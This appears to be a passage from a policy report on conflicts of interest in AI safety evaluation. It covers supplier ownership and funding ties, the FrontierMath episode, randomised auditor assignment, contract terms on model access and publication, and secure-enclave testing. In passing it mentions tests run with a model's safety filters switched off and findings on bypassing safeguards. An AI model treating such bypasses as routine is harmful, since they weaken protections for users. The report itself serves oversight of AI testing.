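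The 2025 assurances deal mainly with customer data, which was the concern of Scale's customers. Recusal could keep Wang out of a board decision about DualChem, but it would not settle who scores a Meta model or who checks the result. Customer-data rules also don't clearly protect the test questions from Scale's other teams. In October 2026, Scale's research arm, Scale Labs, announced that it was giving away the software Scale uses to build practice environments for training AI agents. In June it had launched a separate drug discovery benchmark that includes calculating chemical properties (Siegel, 2026, *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?*). A company that writes both training material and secret tests in related subjects needs an internal barrier between the teams, and the commissioner should be able to inspect it.

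Scale has a reasonable defence. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company kept the questions secret so that models could not have seen them, and that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also has a strong commercial reason not to favour Meta, because Google and OpenAI could take their business elsewhere if they caught it doing so. OpenAI's finance chief said after the deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. The institute also chose Scale before Meta bought its stake in the company.

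There is no public evidence that Scale favoured Meta. The criticism applies at least as much to the institute, which had more than a year between the investment and DualChem to add and publish safeguards. It may have added some privately, but it could still answer most of the open questions by publishing one page that lists the models, the settings, who scored Meta's models and who checked the work.

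### Suppliers with several clients

A supplier can have a conflict even if no developer owns any of it. SecureBio, the biological-risk specialist, works for both CAISSI and the EU's AI Office. In April 2026 it also tested an unreleased model for about a week with the usual filters on biological content switched off, which required the developer's cooperation. Such access makes SecureBio more useful to governments, because it learns what models can do before release. But a developer can refuse access next time, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending it.

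Having several clients can also make a supplier more independent, since losing one matters less. A commissioner should therefore ask which developers a supplier works for, what share of its income comes from each, and what help it gets for free. Gray Swan and Signature Science serve developers too, and excluding every supplier with such ties would rule out a large part of the market.

Technopolis Group has a different sort of conflict. It helped the AI Office prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it is now developing a "technical compliance toolkit" to help enforce the AI Act. Its knowledge of the code is useful, but if a test shows that part of the code is vague or impossible to measure, Technopolis will have to criticise a process it supported. It may also have learned things about the office's plans that other bidders didn't know. This doesn't mean the Commission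 broke its procurement rules, since preparing a code is different from preparing a tender. The office could still ask someone outside the code project to review the parts of the toolkit that depend on the code.

Suppliers also have ties to each other. Scale Labs' *Papers* lists a November 2025 paper on biological-risk tests by researchers from Scale, SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities. Co-authorship is normal in a small field and a much weaker tie than ownership, but it matters when a commissioner wants one supplier to check another's work. Colleagues who developed a method together may miss the same flaws in it, and may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

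### From disclosure to exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. The supplier lists its owners, directors, main customers and any free access to models, and the commissioner publishes the important parts beside the results. This costs very little, but it only warns readers about possible bias without reducing it. The disclosure also has to be kept up to date. A declaration signed by Scale in February 2025, for example, would not have covered Meta's investment that June. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report changes in ownership within days and allow the commissioner to pause the work.

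Recusal means keeping particular people out of particular decisions. It works when the conflict is an individual's, such as a director who also works for a developer or an engineer who recently trained one of the models. It helps much less when the whole company depends on the developer, because whoever replaces the recused person works for the same company.

A stronger safeguard is for the supplier to write only the questions and the marking guide, while someone else chooses the models, runs them and marks the answers. This stops the supplier from giving one model better settings or quietly dropping a result. The supplier can still write questions that suit one model, deliberately or not. To limit this, a commissioner can have a second group write some of the questions and see whether the models' ranking changes.

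Replication keeps the original supplier in charge but has an independent team repeat part of its work. In an invented example, the team runs six models on 600 questions, producing 3,600 answers. A computer marks them all, and an expert re-marks one in ten, or 360. At ten minutes each and £75 an hour, the re-marking takes 60 hours and costs £4,500, with computing and setup on top. Checking a question set should cost far less than writing one, but repeating an uplift study with human volunteers would cost nearly as much as the original.

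If a supplier's owner has a model in the comparison, the supplier should not score any of the models. Excluding it only from scoring its owner's model isn't enough, because it could help its owner just as well by marking rivals harshly.

| Remedy | Best used for | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Minor ties, and as a minimum for every supplier | Any bias that already exists |
| Recusal | One person's job, shares or past work | A whole company's dependence on a developer |
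| Separating design from scoring | Suppliers with rare knowledge and a serious conflict | Questions that favour one model |
| Replication | Results that will affect an important decision | Mistakes that both teams share |
| Exclusion | Enforcement, or a supplier that refuses other safeguards | The loss of its expertise |

### Do the best experts all have conflicts?

One objection to any of the stronger remedies is that the best people already work for conflicted suppliers, and there is a lot of truth in this. A firm that sells training data to developers employs people who know where models go wrong, and it can find and pay hundreds of specialists. Fenkell said that Scale brought skill and capacity in building evaluations to its partnership, while the government brought knowledge of the risks. There is also little competition in some areas. NIST received only two bids for its order for cyber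 tests, and a strict rule on developer ties might have left it with none.

This is a good argument for letting a conflicted supplier write questions, but a much weaker one for letting it score the answers alone. Writing a realistic question about chemical synthesis takes a skilled chemist, whereas running 600 finished questions through a model takes competent engineers and a clear marking guide. The commissioner should in any case choose which models to compare and decide what counts as a pass.

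Suppliers can fairly object that other people will run their tests badly. This is a serious concern for agent tasks, because the scores depend so much on the scaffold. To address it, the supplier can demonstrate the whole test to the commissioner's staff, using a model from a developer the supplier has no ties to, and then hand the test over. Using a second team also adds another group that could leak the questions, though a public institute can avoid most of that risk by doing the scoring itself.

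For most research and early-warning work, the sensible default is to hire the conflicted expert to design the test and have someone else score it. Enforcement needs a stricter rule, both because Article 92 requires independence and because a fine or product ban is hard to defend if the evidence came from a company that stood to gain from the penalty.

### Checking one set of scores

Suppose a supplier owned by a developer scores its owner's model at 70 and a rival at 60. An independent lab then tests the same two models and gets 62 and 59. The owner's model is ahead in both tests, but its lead is much bigger in the supplier's:

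unexplained advantage = (70 − 60) − (62 − 59) = 10 − 3 = 7 points.

A seven-point difference would matter on a test like DualChem, where typical accuracy was only about 17 points below the best. But the supplier's bias is only one possible cause of such a difference.

Chance is another. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, 408 multiple-choice questions on dangerous chemistry gave each score a 95% margin of error of 4.2 to 4.6 points. With 600 questions, the margin for scores like those in the example is just under 4 points. If the supplier and the lab each drew a fresh set of 600 questions for each model, the margins would combine to

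√(3.7² + 3.9² + 3.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 7.7 points,

so chance alone could produce a gap of 7. Using the same 600 questions throughout makes the check much sharper. If a model's result changes on 60 of them from one run to the next, equally often in each direction, the margin for the whole comparison falls to about 3.6 points. A gap of 7 would then need another explanation.

The settings may explain the difference. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. If the supplier let its owner's model reason for longer than the lab did, and this added 5 points (another invented figure), only 2 of the 7 points would be left to explain. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the model or used different automatic graders.

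Refusals could explain the entire gap. The table shows how two marking rules would produce both sets of scores from the same answers to 600 questions.

| | Owner's model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 372 | 354 |
| Refusals | 69 | 10 |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 372 ÷ 600 = 62% | 354 ÷ 600 = 59% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 372 ÷ 531 = 70% | 354 ÷ 590 = 60% |

An evaluation can reasonably count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out of the score. Counting them as wrong measures how much help a user gets, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring what the model knows. The commissioner should set the rule before anyone runs a model, so that the supplier can't choose it after seeing the scores.

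If a large gap remains, the commissioner should ask both teams for their model versions, settings and complete records of answers. Someone who does not know which model wrote which answer can then re-mark a sample. If the gap disappears, the original marking was probably at fault. If it remains, both teams should run the models again with identical settings. Finally, the commissioner can use new questions from an independent author, because a test that suits the owner's model will favour it no matter who runs the test.

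The comparison can also miss a bias that favors all developers equally. A supplier that depends on every developer might give each of them an extra 5 points, and the unexplained advantage would still be zero. The commissioner should therefore compare the two teams' average scores as well as the gaps between models.

The buyer should also decide in advance whether a high or a low score would help the supplier's owner. A developer usually wants high scores, but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous knowledge. In the report on Meta's coding model, which assesses whether the model adds to existing risks, the model has the lowest chemistry score of the four compared, 64.6%. A check that only looked for inflated scores would miss a supplier that made its owner's model look safer by running it badly.

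## Deciding whether to take money or other help from developers

Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, but a developer can gain influence over testing without owning part of a supplier. It can give money to a research fund, pay an evaluator directly, provide free computing power or lend staff. Public budgets for testing are small, so commissioners and suppliers can't easily turn down every such offer. The risk of accepting depends mainly on the kind of help and who decides how to use it.

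### Four kinds of help

A gift to a fund that supports many projects gives the donor little control over any one result, since the donor doesn't hire the researchers. The gift can still affect which subjects the fund covers and which proposals win. For example, a company might sincerely prefer research on making models follow instructions to research on whether it should release them at all, and the fund's managers have a reason to favor the same work if they hope for a second gift.

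A developer that pays an evaluator directly also chooses the evaluator, agrees the scope of the work and can hire someone else next time. The evaluator can please its client without falsifying anything, for example by writing that it "found no evidence" of a danger when a stricter assessor would have written that a week was too short to look for one.

Developers often provide free computing and free access to their models together. A commissioner can pay for its own computing, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to sell. Control over access lets the developer affect when testing starts, which version of the model the evaluator sees and how many times the evaluator can run each task.

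Staff time is probably the easiest kind of help to underestimate. A developer's engineers know its models well, and an hour with one of them might save a tester a week. But they can also steer a test towards things their company already does well, simply by explaining which tasks they consider realistic. Checking the scores afterwards won't reveal this influence, because it affects the design of the test.

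### Developers' money in a public fund

AISI accepted developers' money for one of its research funds, the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included governments, philanthropists, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million for 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, or $7.5 million according to its own *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

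That makes OpenAI's share of the fund

£5.6 million ÷ £27 million = 21%,

which would pay for about 12 projects at the average of £450,000 each. The developers' combined share is harder to work out, because AISI's announcement gives no separate figures for Anthropic or Microsoft. AWS also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln Appointed to Expert Advisory Board* (2025), and it is unclear whether the £27 million includes them.

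AISI's research sponsors reviewed more than 800 applications, and AISI shortlisted 101. As in the Challenge Fund, the sponsors then helped with the full proposals but could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives "advocacy bias" as the reason. A Selection Board Panel made the funding decisions.

These are good arrangements, but a developer in the coalition could still have had a say in which projects won. UK AISI's *How to apply* says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than AISI's parent department could set their own grant terms. Neither document names the members of the deciding panel or says which funders did their own scoring.

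OpenAI says that its money did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more of the already vetted projects. AISI had set its priorities and closed applications months before OpenAI joined, which supports this claim for the choice of subjects. The timing is weaker evidence that OpenAI did not influence the choice between vetted proposals, because AISI announced OpenAI's gift and the 60 winners together. Anthropic and AWS had been partners from the start, so the timing is not evidence that they had no influence.

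UK AISI lists seven outside advisers who also help guide the fund's direction, including a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind whose place was still to be confirmed. A developer's perspective is useful among seven advisers. AISI could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing who sat on the deciding panel and which funder paid for each project.

Even if developers did influence the choice of projects, the damage would be limited, because the Alignment Project mostly pays for new methods, such as ways to make the results of AI training more predictable. Their influence could leave a subject they find awkward without funding, but it would not raise any company's test score.

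The AI Safety Fund is a harder case because some of its grants pay for tests of the kind of models its donors sell. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers. Developers and philanthropists set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has funded SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois to test agents' cybersecurity risks.

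The forum says it chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals through a rigorous review. That may well be true, but a test that makes leading models look dangerous could embarrass the companies that paid for it. A public commissioner that wants to contribute to such a fund should first ask for a selection panel without a developer majority and a rule that donors see the results no earlier than anyone else.

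Voluntary gifts don't guarantee continuity either. In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI gave no reason there, so it would be unfair to blame the donors. Still, researchers who had waited for the summer round had to look elsewhere for support.

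### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI. Epoch announced it in November 2024, when leading models could solve less than 2% of the problems. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. The public learned at the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

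Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. Epoch had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and it has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

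Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until after one of its contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been informed.

Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that many of them did not know. Some might have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known that a developer would get their solutions.

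Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had not seen a held-out set that Epoch could use to check scores independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score before using it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. Epoch later said that OpenAI would also get the 50 held-out questions, but not the solutions.

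None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a developer can benefit from owning a benchmark without training on it. It can test dozens of unfinished versions of a model, see which changes raise the score and keep those. Rivals without a copy could not do the same, so comparing their models with OpenAI's would not have been entirely fair.

A held-out set of 50 problems is also too small to catch anything subtle. If a model solves 25% of them, the 95% margin of error is

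1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 12 percentage points.

Such a set could expose a model that had memorised most of its answers, because the model's score would fall sharply. But the set could not reliably detect an advantage of five points. To reduce the margin of error to five points, Epoch would need about 290 held-out problems, almost as many as OpenAI commissioned in total.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. It kept working for developers. OpenAI commissioned another set of even harder problems, and Epoch AI's *Support us* lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic as a client for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

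Better disclosure would have prevented most of the anger, but it would not have removed OpenAI's advantage. A public commissioner that shares the cost of a benchmark with a developer should own the questions, withhold the solutions from every developer, and name the co-funding developer in the first announcement. If the developer won't agree to these terms, it probably wants a private test for its own engineers, which it can fund itself.

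### Evaluators that refuse payment and evaluators that charge

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. According to METR, most of its income comes from donations, and it does not accept any from employees of leading developers. Its founder, Barnes, had written earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

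METR does accept free use of developers' models, in amounts it describes as significant. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that several companies also gave it free access for research unconnected to any particular evaluation. METR therefore faces the same pressure as SecureBio to stay on good terms with developers.

Refusing developers' fees can make it harder to hire staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay. METR also gets some of its funding from governments, through AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. A government funder has its own preferences about what to test, though it has less reason than a developer to want a particular model to look safe.

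Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. According to its statement *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any job in which the payment depends on the findings, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

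These rules prevent the crudest forms of influence, but an evaluator whose fee for this report is guaranteed may still worry about getting the next contract. Apollo's published rules don't limit the share of its income that can come from one developer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites METR's report on GPT-5 as one published after such a review.

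An evaluator that refuses every payment may still have to show its report to the developer before publishing it. A review for accuracy can improve the report, but it also gives the developer a chance to ask for gentler wording. Excerpts that OpenAI published from its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. A commissioner should therefore ask a supplier about such agreements before hiring it, and ask it to get permission to share any terms that affect the work.

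### The trial of auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own examiners comes from Gujarat, in western India, where certain industrial plants had to have private auditors check their pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor and could drop it after a year, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*. An auditor that reported too much pollution could therefore lose the client.

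Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233 to the new ones. In the new group, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Independent teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie's 2019 report on the trial.

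The researchers also sent teams to take their own readings at plants in both groups. They compared these with the auditors' readings to measure how far the reports were from the truth, which is usually impossible in a study of auditing.

Under the old system, almost 75% of audits put emissions of particulates (fine dust and soot) just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system only 19% did, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). False reports that a plant was obeying the law fell by about 80% across several air and water pollutants. IGC describes the new auditors' reports as statistically equal to the truth.

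The plants in the new group then reduced their pollution. This is the most encouraging result, because more honest reports would matter much less if nobody acted on them. Gujarat's regulator reformed the system in 2015 and required auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The trial tested several changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat checks, or the central pool might have mattered less than the bonus. A commissioner that copies only the cheapest part can't count on the same effect.

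### From chimneys to AI models

An AI evaluator that a developer chooses, pays and can replace has much the same incentive as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. Commissioners could look for the same pattern in the results. If a surprising number of models score just below the threshold above which developers will treat a model as dangerous, someone should investigate. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and a commissioner that tests ten leading models a year may never have enough results to see the pattern.

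AI evaluations are also harder to check than measurements of chimney dust. A second team can measure the dust from the same chimney with the same instrument, and a large difference between the results is suspicious. Two honest teams testing the same AI model can get different results because their scaffolds or settings differ, so an evaluator that wants to please its client can make a weak attempt and claim that it did its best.

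A simple calculation shows why this matters for spot checks. Suppose an evaluator expects to gain £100,000 in future business by softening a report. A spot check discourages it only if

loss if caught > gain ÷ (share of reports checked × chance that a check finds the problem).

If 20% of reports are checked and the checks always find the problem, the evaluator must stand to lose more than £500,000. If the checks find the problem only half the time, that rises to £1 million. These numbers are invented, but a small evaluator may not have £1 million of business to lose. Random assignment reduces the temptation because the client can no longer reward the evaluator with another contract.

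Gujarat could require a plant by law to accept its assigned auditor, but a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually deny them access to an unreleased model. A commissioner can copy the Gujarat system almost immediately for models that anyone can download, but for a closed model it would need either a legal power or an agreement signed before the developer knows who the evaluator will be.

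### Who should pay?

The case for making developers pay is strong. They create the risk and earn money from the models, and the largest could easily pay CAISSI's whole annual budget. If taxpayers or charities pay for testing, they subsidise a check that the company arguably ought to fund as a cost of selling its product. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in established industries. Without fair pay, they will keep losing staff to the companies they test.

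The argument against taking money from the company being tested is that it corrupts the test. The evidence from Gujarat's old audit system is hard to dismiss, since three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell in a narrow band that suited their clients. AI researchers may care more about safety than those auditors cared about dust, and some would resign before changing a result. But a commissioner shouldn't have to rely on every evaluator being that principled, especially when small choices about wording and effort can favour a client without any lie.

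Both arguments can be right, because paying for a test doesn't have to mean controlling the evaluator. Under Gujarat's new rules, no plant could choose its auditor, negotiate the fee or offer the same auditor the next year's work. A developer could pay the full cost of testing on those terms and have little financial influence over the result. But the developer would still control access to the model, so payment terms alone can't settle the question.

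OpenAI's published terms meet only part of this standard. The fee doesn't depend on the findings, but OpenAI invites the assessors and can choose different ones for its next model.

### Ways to take the money without the influence

A commissioner has several ways to collect money from developers and pay evaluators with it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who picks the evaluator | Main weakness |
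|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | Developer and evaluator | Developer | Evaluator wants repeat business |
| Voluntary pool | Each donor | Fund's panel | Donors can stop giving |
| Blind pool | Each donor | Fund's panel, without telling donors | Evaluators can often guess whose model they have |
| Levy | Law or regulator | Commissioner | Needs legislation |
| Levy with random assignment | Law or regulator | A draw among qualified evaluators | Few evaluators to draw from |

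A levy is a compulsory charge, so a developer can't reduce it to punish a critical report, but the formula for setting it needs care. If testing costs £12 million a year and covers eight models, a charge per model would be £1.5 million. That would give a developer a reason to call its next release a minor update and avoid the test. It could also ruin a new company, though a giant one could easily afford it.

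A charge based on revenue avoids both problems. A company with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay £4.8 million however many models it released, and one with 1% would pay £120,000. The government would still have to decide which revenue to count, since some developers earn most of their money from advertising or cloud computing. It would also have to protect the fund from ministers, who could otherwise cut the testing and keep the levy.

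Until a legislature acts, a commissioner can get some of the benefit by asking developers for several years' money in advance. A developer that has already put £6 million into a fund to cover three years can't threaten to withhold it in year two. It can refuse to renew, but by then the commissioner will have published several rounds of results and had time to find other donors.

A blind pool hides information that could lead to favours. Donors to a research fund don't need to know which projects their money supports, and the fund can easily withhold this until it announces the grants. Hiding a developer's identity from an evaluator is harder, because the evaluator usually has to arrange access with the company. With a question set, the commissioner can run the models itself and send the answers to markers without the models' names. That won't work as well for agent tasks, because a model's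 behaviour often reveals who made it.

Random assignment works best with many qualified evaluators, and AI testing has few. If three firms could test a model's knowledge of biology, a fair draw gives the developer's preferred firm a one-in-three chance. That chance rises to one in two if the developer can reject one firm without giving a reason, and if it can reject two, it has chosen its own evaluator. A developer should be able to object only on stated grounds, such as a firm's work for a rival, and the commissioner should decide whether the objection is valid.

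The draw also shouldn't happen too often, because an evaluator that has just learned how a developer's systems work will evaluate the next model better than a newcomer would. Drawing again after every second or third release would keep some of that knowledge while preventing a permanent relationship. If only one firm is qualified, a draw is pointless, and the commissioner should spend the money on helping a second firm develop the skills.

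Apollo Research describes charging its clients as the right approach until other mechanisms become promising, which leaves open a change of this kind. Evaluators might well support a central pool that paid them properly. Developers could no longer pick their assessors, but each would know that its rivals couldn't pick friendly ones.

### An offer from a developer

In an invented example, a commissioner spends £10 million a year on AI safety, and a developer offers it a £3 million cash gift, £1 million in computing credits and two engineers for six months. The cash would be 23% of the resulting £13 million budget, close to OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project.

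The commissioner could reasonably accept the £3 million for grants to outside researchers working on new methods, provided that the developer pays in advance and has no vote on the winners. It should not use the money for the salaries of staff who test the developer's models. If the gift ends after a year, the commissioner can award fewer grants, but if the gift had been paying salaries, it would have to dismiss staff or ask the developer for more.

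The commissioner can also use the credits for work on those grants, as long as researchers who need another company's computers can have cash instead. For tests that compare the developer with its rivals, the commissioner should pay for its own computing. Otherwise it might run the donor's model 20 times on each task and a rival's only five times, because the rival charges for every run. More attempts give a model more chances to succeed, so the comparison could favour the donor even if the staff acted honestly.

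The engineers can explain how the model connects to other software and help fix technical faults. They shouldn't write tasks, see held-out questions or comment on draft conclusions, except in a short factual check offered to every developer in the comparison. The commissioner should publish the value of all three kinds of help on the day it accepts them. If the developer wants its involvement kept secret, even for a few months, the commissioner should turn down the offer.

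## Setting terms for model access, secrecy and safe testing

Even a supplier that takes no money from developers has to run its tests on their models. The developer wants to protect an unreleased model, and the commissioner wants to keep the developer from seeing the test questions, so the contract has to specify who can see what. It also has to cover what happens if an AI agent does something unintended during a test.

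### Routes to a model

The easiest way for a supplier to test a model is through the public interface, where it pays to send questions to the developer's servers. The supplier gets the same model and safety filters as ordinary users, so the results show what the public could do with the model but not the most it can do. The developer may be able to log the questions, and it can update the model between runs. The contract should therefore require the supplier to record the model version and date of every run.

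A second route is to use a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed. A supplier may have its own arrangement with the developer, as SecureBio presumably did for its week with an unreleased model. The developer's terms may then conflict with the commissioner's, for example on who can read the model's answers, so the commissioner should see those terms before signing.

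The third route is for the supplier to work under the commissioner's own agreement with the developer. Either the supplier's staff use the commissioner's access, or they write the test and the commissioner's staff run it. The developer has to trust only one organisation, and the commissioner negotiates once for all its suppliers, but the agreement has to allow suppliers to take part.

A model that anyone can download avoids most of these problems, but somebody still has to run it. In February 2026 NIST looked for companies that could host such models for CAISSI, then called CAISI. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, the notice specified that hosts should not retain inference data (the questions sent to a model and its answers). Otherwise the hosting company would build up a copy of the government's tests.

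### Can the US centre share its access with contractors?

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on testing, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

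The institute's successor, CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had renegotiated the two older ones to match the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements support testing on classified systems and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

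None of these public accounts mentions contractors. Developers evidently agreed to let several agencies use the access, but that doesn't mean they would agree to let a private company use it, especially one that also works for their rivals. NIST describes the centre as making voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, but an agreement with an evaluator can't by itself give the evaluator rights over another company's model.

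The full agreements may well address contractors, but the administration has been reluctant to publish this kind of material. It declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A contractor that has not seen written permission should assume that it cannot use the centre's access.

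This matters little for work like NIST's order with Analygence, which was to develop tasks that government staff can run. Red-teaming and uplift studies are harder to divide between contractor and staff, since the contractor's people have to use the model themselves. A commissioner that plans to buy such work should negotiate this access with the developer before choosing a supplier. It could ask the developer to accept named individuals who work on the commissioner's computers under the same secrecy rules as its own staff.

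### Who keeps the questions, and who owns them

One organisation, usually the commissioner, should keep the master copy of the held-out set and record everyone who opens it. The supplier should delete its copies after delivery, apart from anything it needs for agreed maintenance. The commissioner can change a few words in each copy it gives out, using different changes each time and keeping the meaning the same, so that it can tell whose copy leaked if a question later turns up online.

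A ban on reuse stops the supplier from selling the questions again, either as training data or as a test for another client. It should cover drafts, rejected questions and close paraphrases as well as the final version. But a ban on all work in the same subject would be too broad. A chemist who has written 50 questions on synthesis can't avoid using the same knowledge in later work, and few good suppliers would agree to give up their other customers. The contract can still let the supplier reuse its general methods and software.

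A reasonable arrangement is for the commissioner to own the questions and the supplier to own the software, with a permanent licence that lets the commissioner use the software, change it and give it to another supplier. Without the right to pass it on, the commissioner would depend on the original supplier for every repair. An outside funder shouldn't own the questions, as Epoch found when it needed OpenAI's permission to show anyone the FrontierMath problems. The contract should also cover the records of models' answers, which the next supplier will need to compare old and new results.

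Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards or evidence that it can help someone build a weapon. The contract should name one person on each side to receive such findings and say how quickly the supplier must report them. It should also allow the commissioner to warn other developers, because an attack on one model often works on others, as Gray Swan's contest showed.

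The developer will want time to fix any problem the supplier finds before anyone talks about it. That is fair, but without a time limit the developer can keep a finding secret for years by saying the problem is not yet fixed. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A contract could set the same limit, after which the supplier may publish the conclusion without the method.

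### Correcting facts and blocking publication

A developer should normally see a draft of the report so that the supplier can fix mistakes, such as testing an old version of the model or misunderstanding a setting.

A developer with a right to correct facts can point out errors, but the supplier decides whether to change the text and can publish on a fixed date. A developer with a right to block can prevent publication until it agrees. The two rights can look similar in a contract. A clause saying the supplier "must obtain the developer's comments before publication" lets the developer stop the report by never replying, whereas one saying the developer "may comment within ten working days" lets the supplier publish when that period ends.

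A confidentiality clause can also let a developer block findings when it only has a right to comment on them. OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, for example, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Every score comes from a model's outputs, so under a broad enough clause a developer could object to any result. The contract should list what is confidential, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training methods and release plans. It should also state that scores, test conditions and general descriptions of behaviour are not confidential.

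In a workable timetable, the supplier might send the developer the draft on 1 March and require comments by 15 March. The supplier would reply by 22 March and publish on 29 March, with any remaining disagreement printed in an appendix. If the developer thinks a passage would help criminals, an independent person named in the contract can remove it, and the supplier still publishes the rest on time.

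The supplier's right to publish must bind the commissioner as well as the developer, because otherwise an official could block a report that the developer could not. The contract should also require the supplier to keep both the draft it sent to the developer and the final version, so that the commissioner can check whether the wording was softened, for example from "dangerous" to "potentially concerning".

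### Testing without revealing the questions or the model

Contracts mostly deal with leaks after they happen. Some technical methods can prevent leaks by letting two organisations run a test together without showing each other their secrets. In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes joint research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

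The research uses OpenMined's PySyft software, among other tools. PySyft lets a researcher analyze data without receiving it. The researcher writes a program using made-up sample data, the data's owner reads the program and runs it on the real data, and the researcher gets back only the agreed result.

That protects the data, but when both the model and the questions are secret, each side needs protection from the other. NIST's announcement sets out aims and not a procedure. One well-known design uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the person operating the machine. A test would go roughly like this:

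1. The developer and the supplier agree on a marking program and on exactly what it will report, such as one score per topic. Both read the code.
2. The developer encrypts its model and the supplier encrypts its questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The enclave produces a signed record of the code it has loaded. Each side checks this against the agreed program, then sends its key to the enclave.
4. Inside the enclave, the model answers the questions and the program marks them.
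5. The agreed scores come out, and the enclave erases everything else.

The developer never sees the questions, and the supplier never sees the model or its answers. Hiding the answers is a protection but also a serious drawback, because nobody can read them to find out whether the marking guide was wrong. The supplier should try the marking program on an open model first, and the two sides could agree to let one trusted person inspect a small sample. The contract should also limit the number of runs, because a developer could otherwise use the scores to tune its model without seeing the questions.

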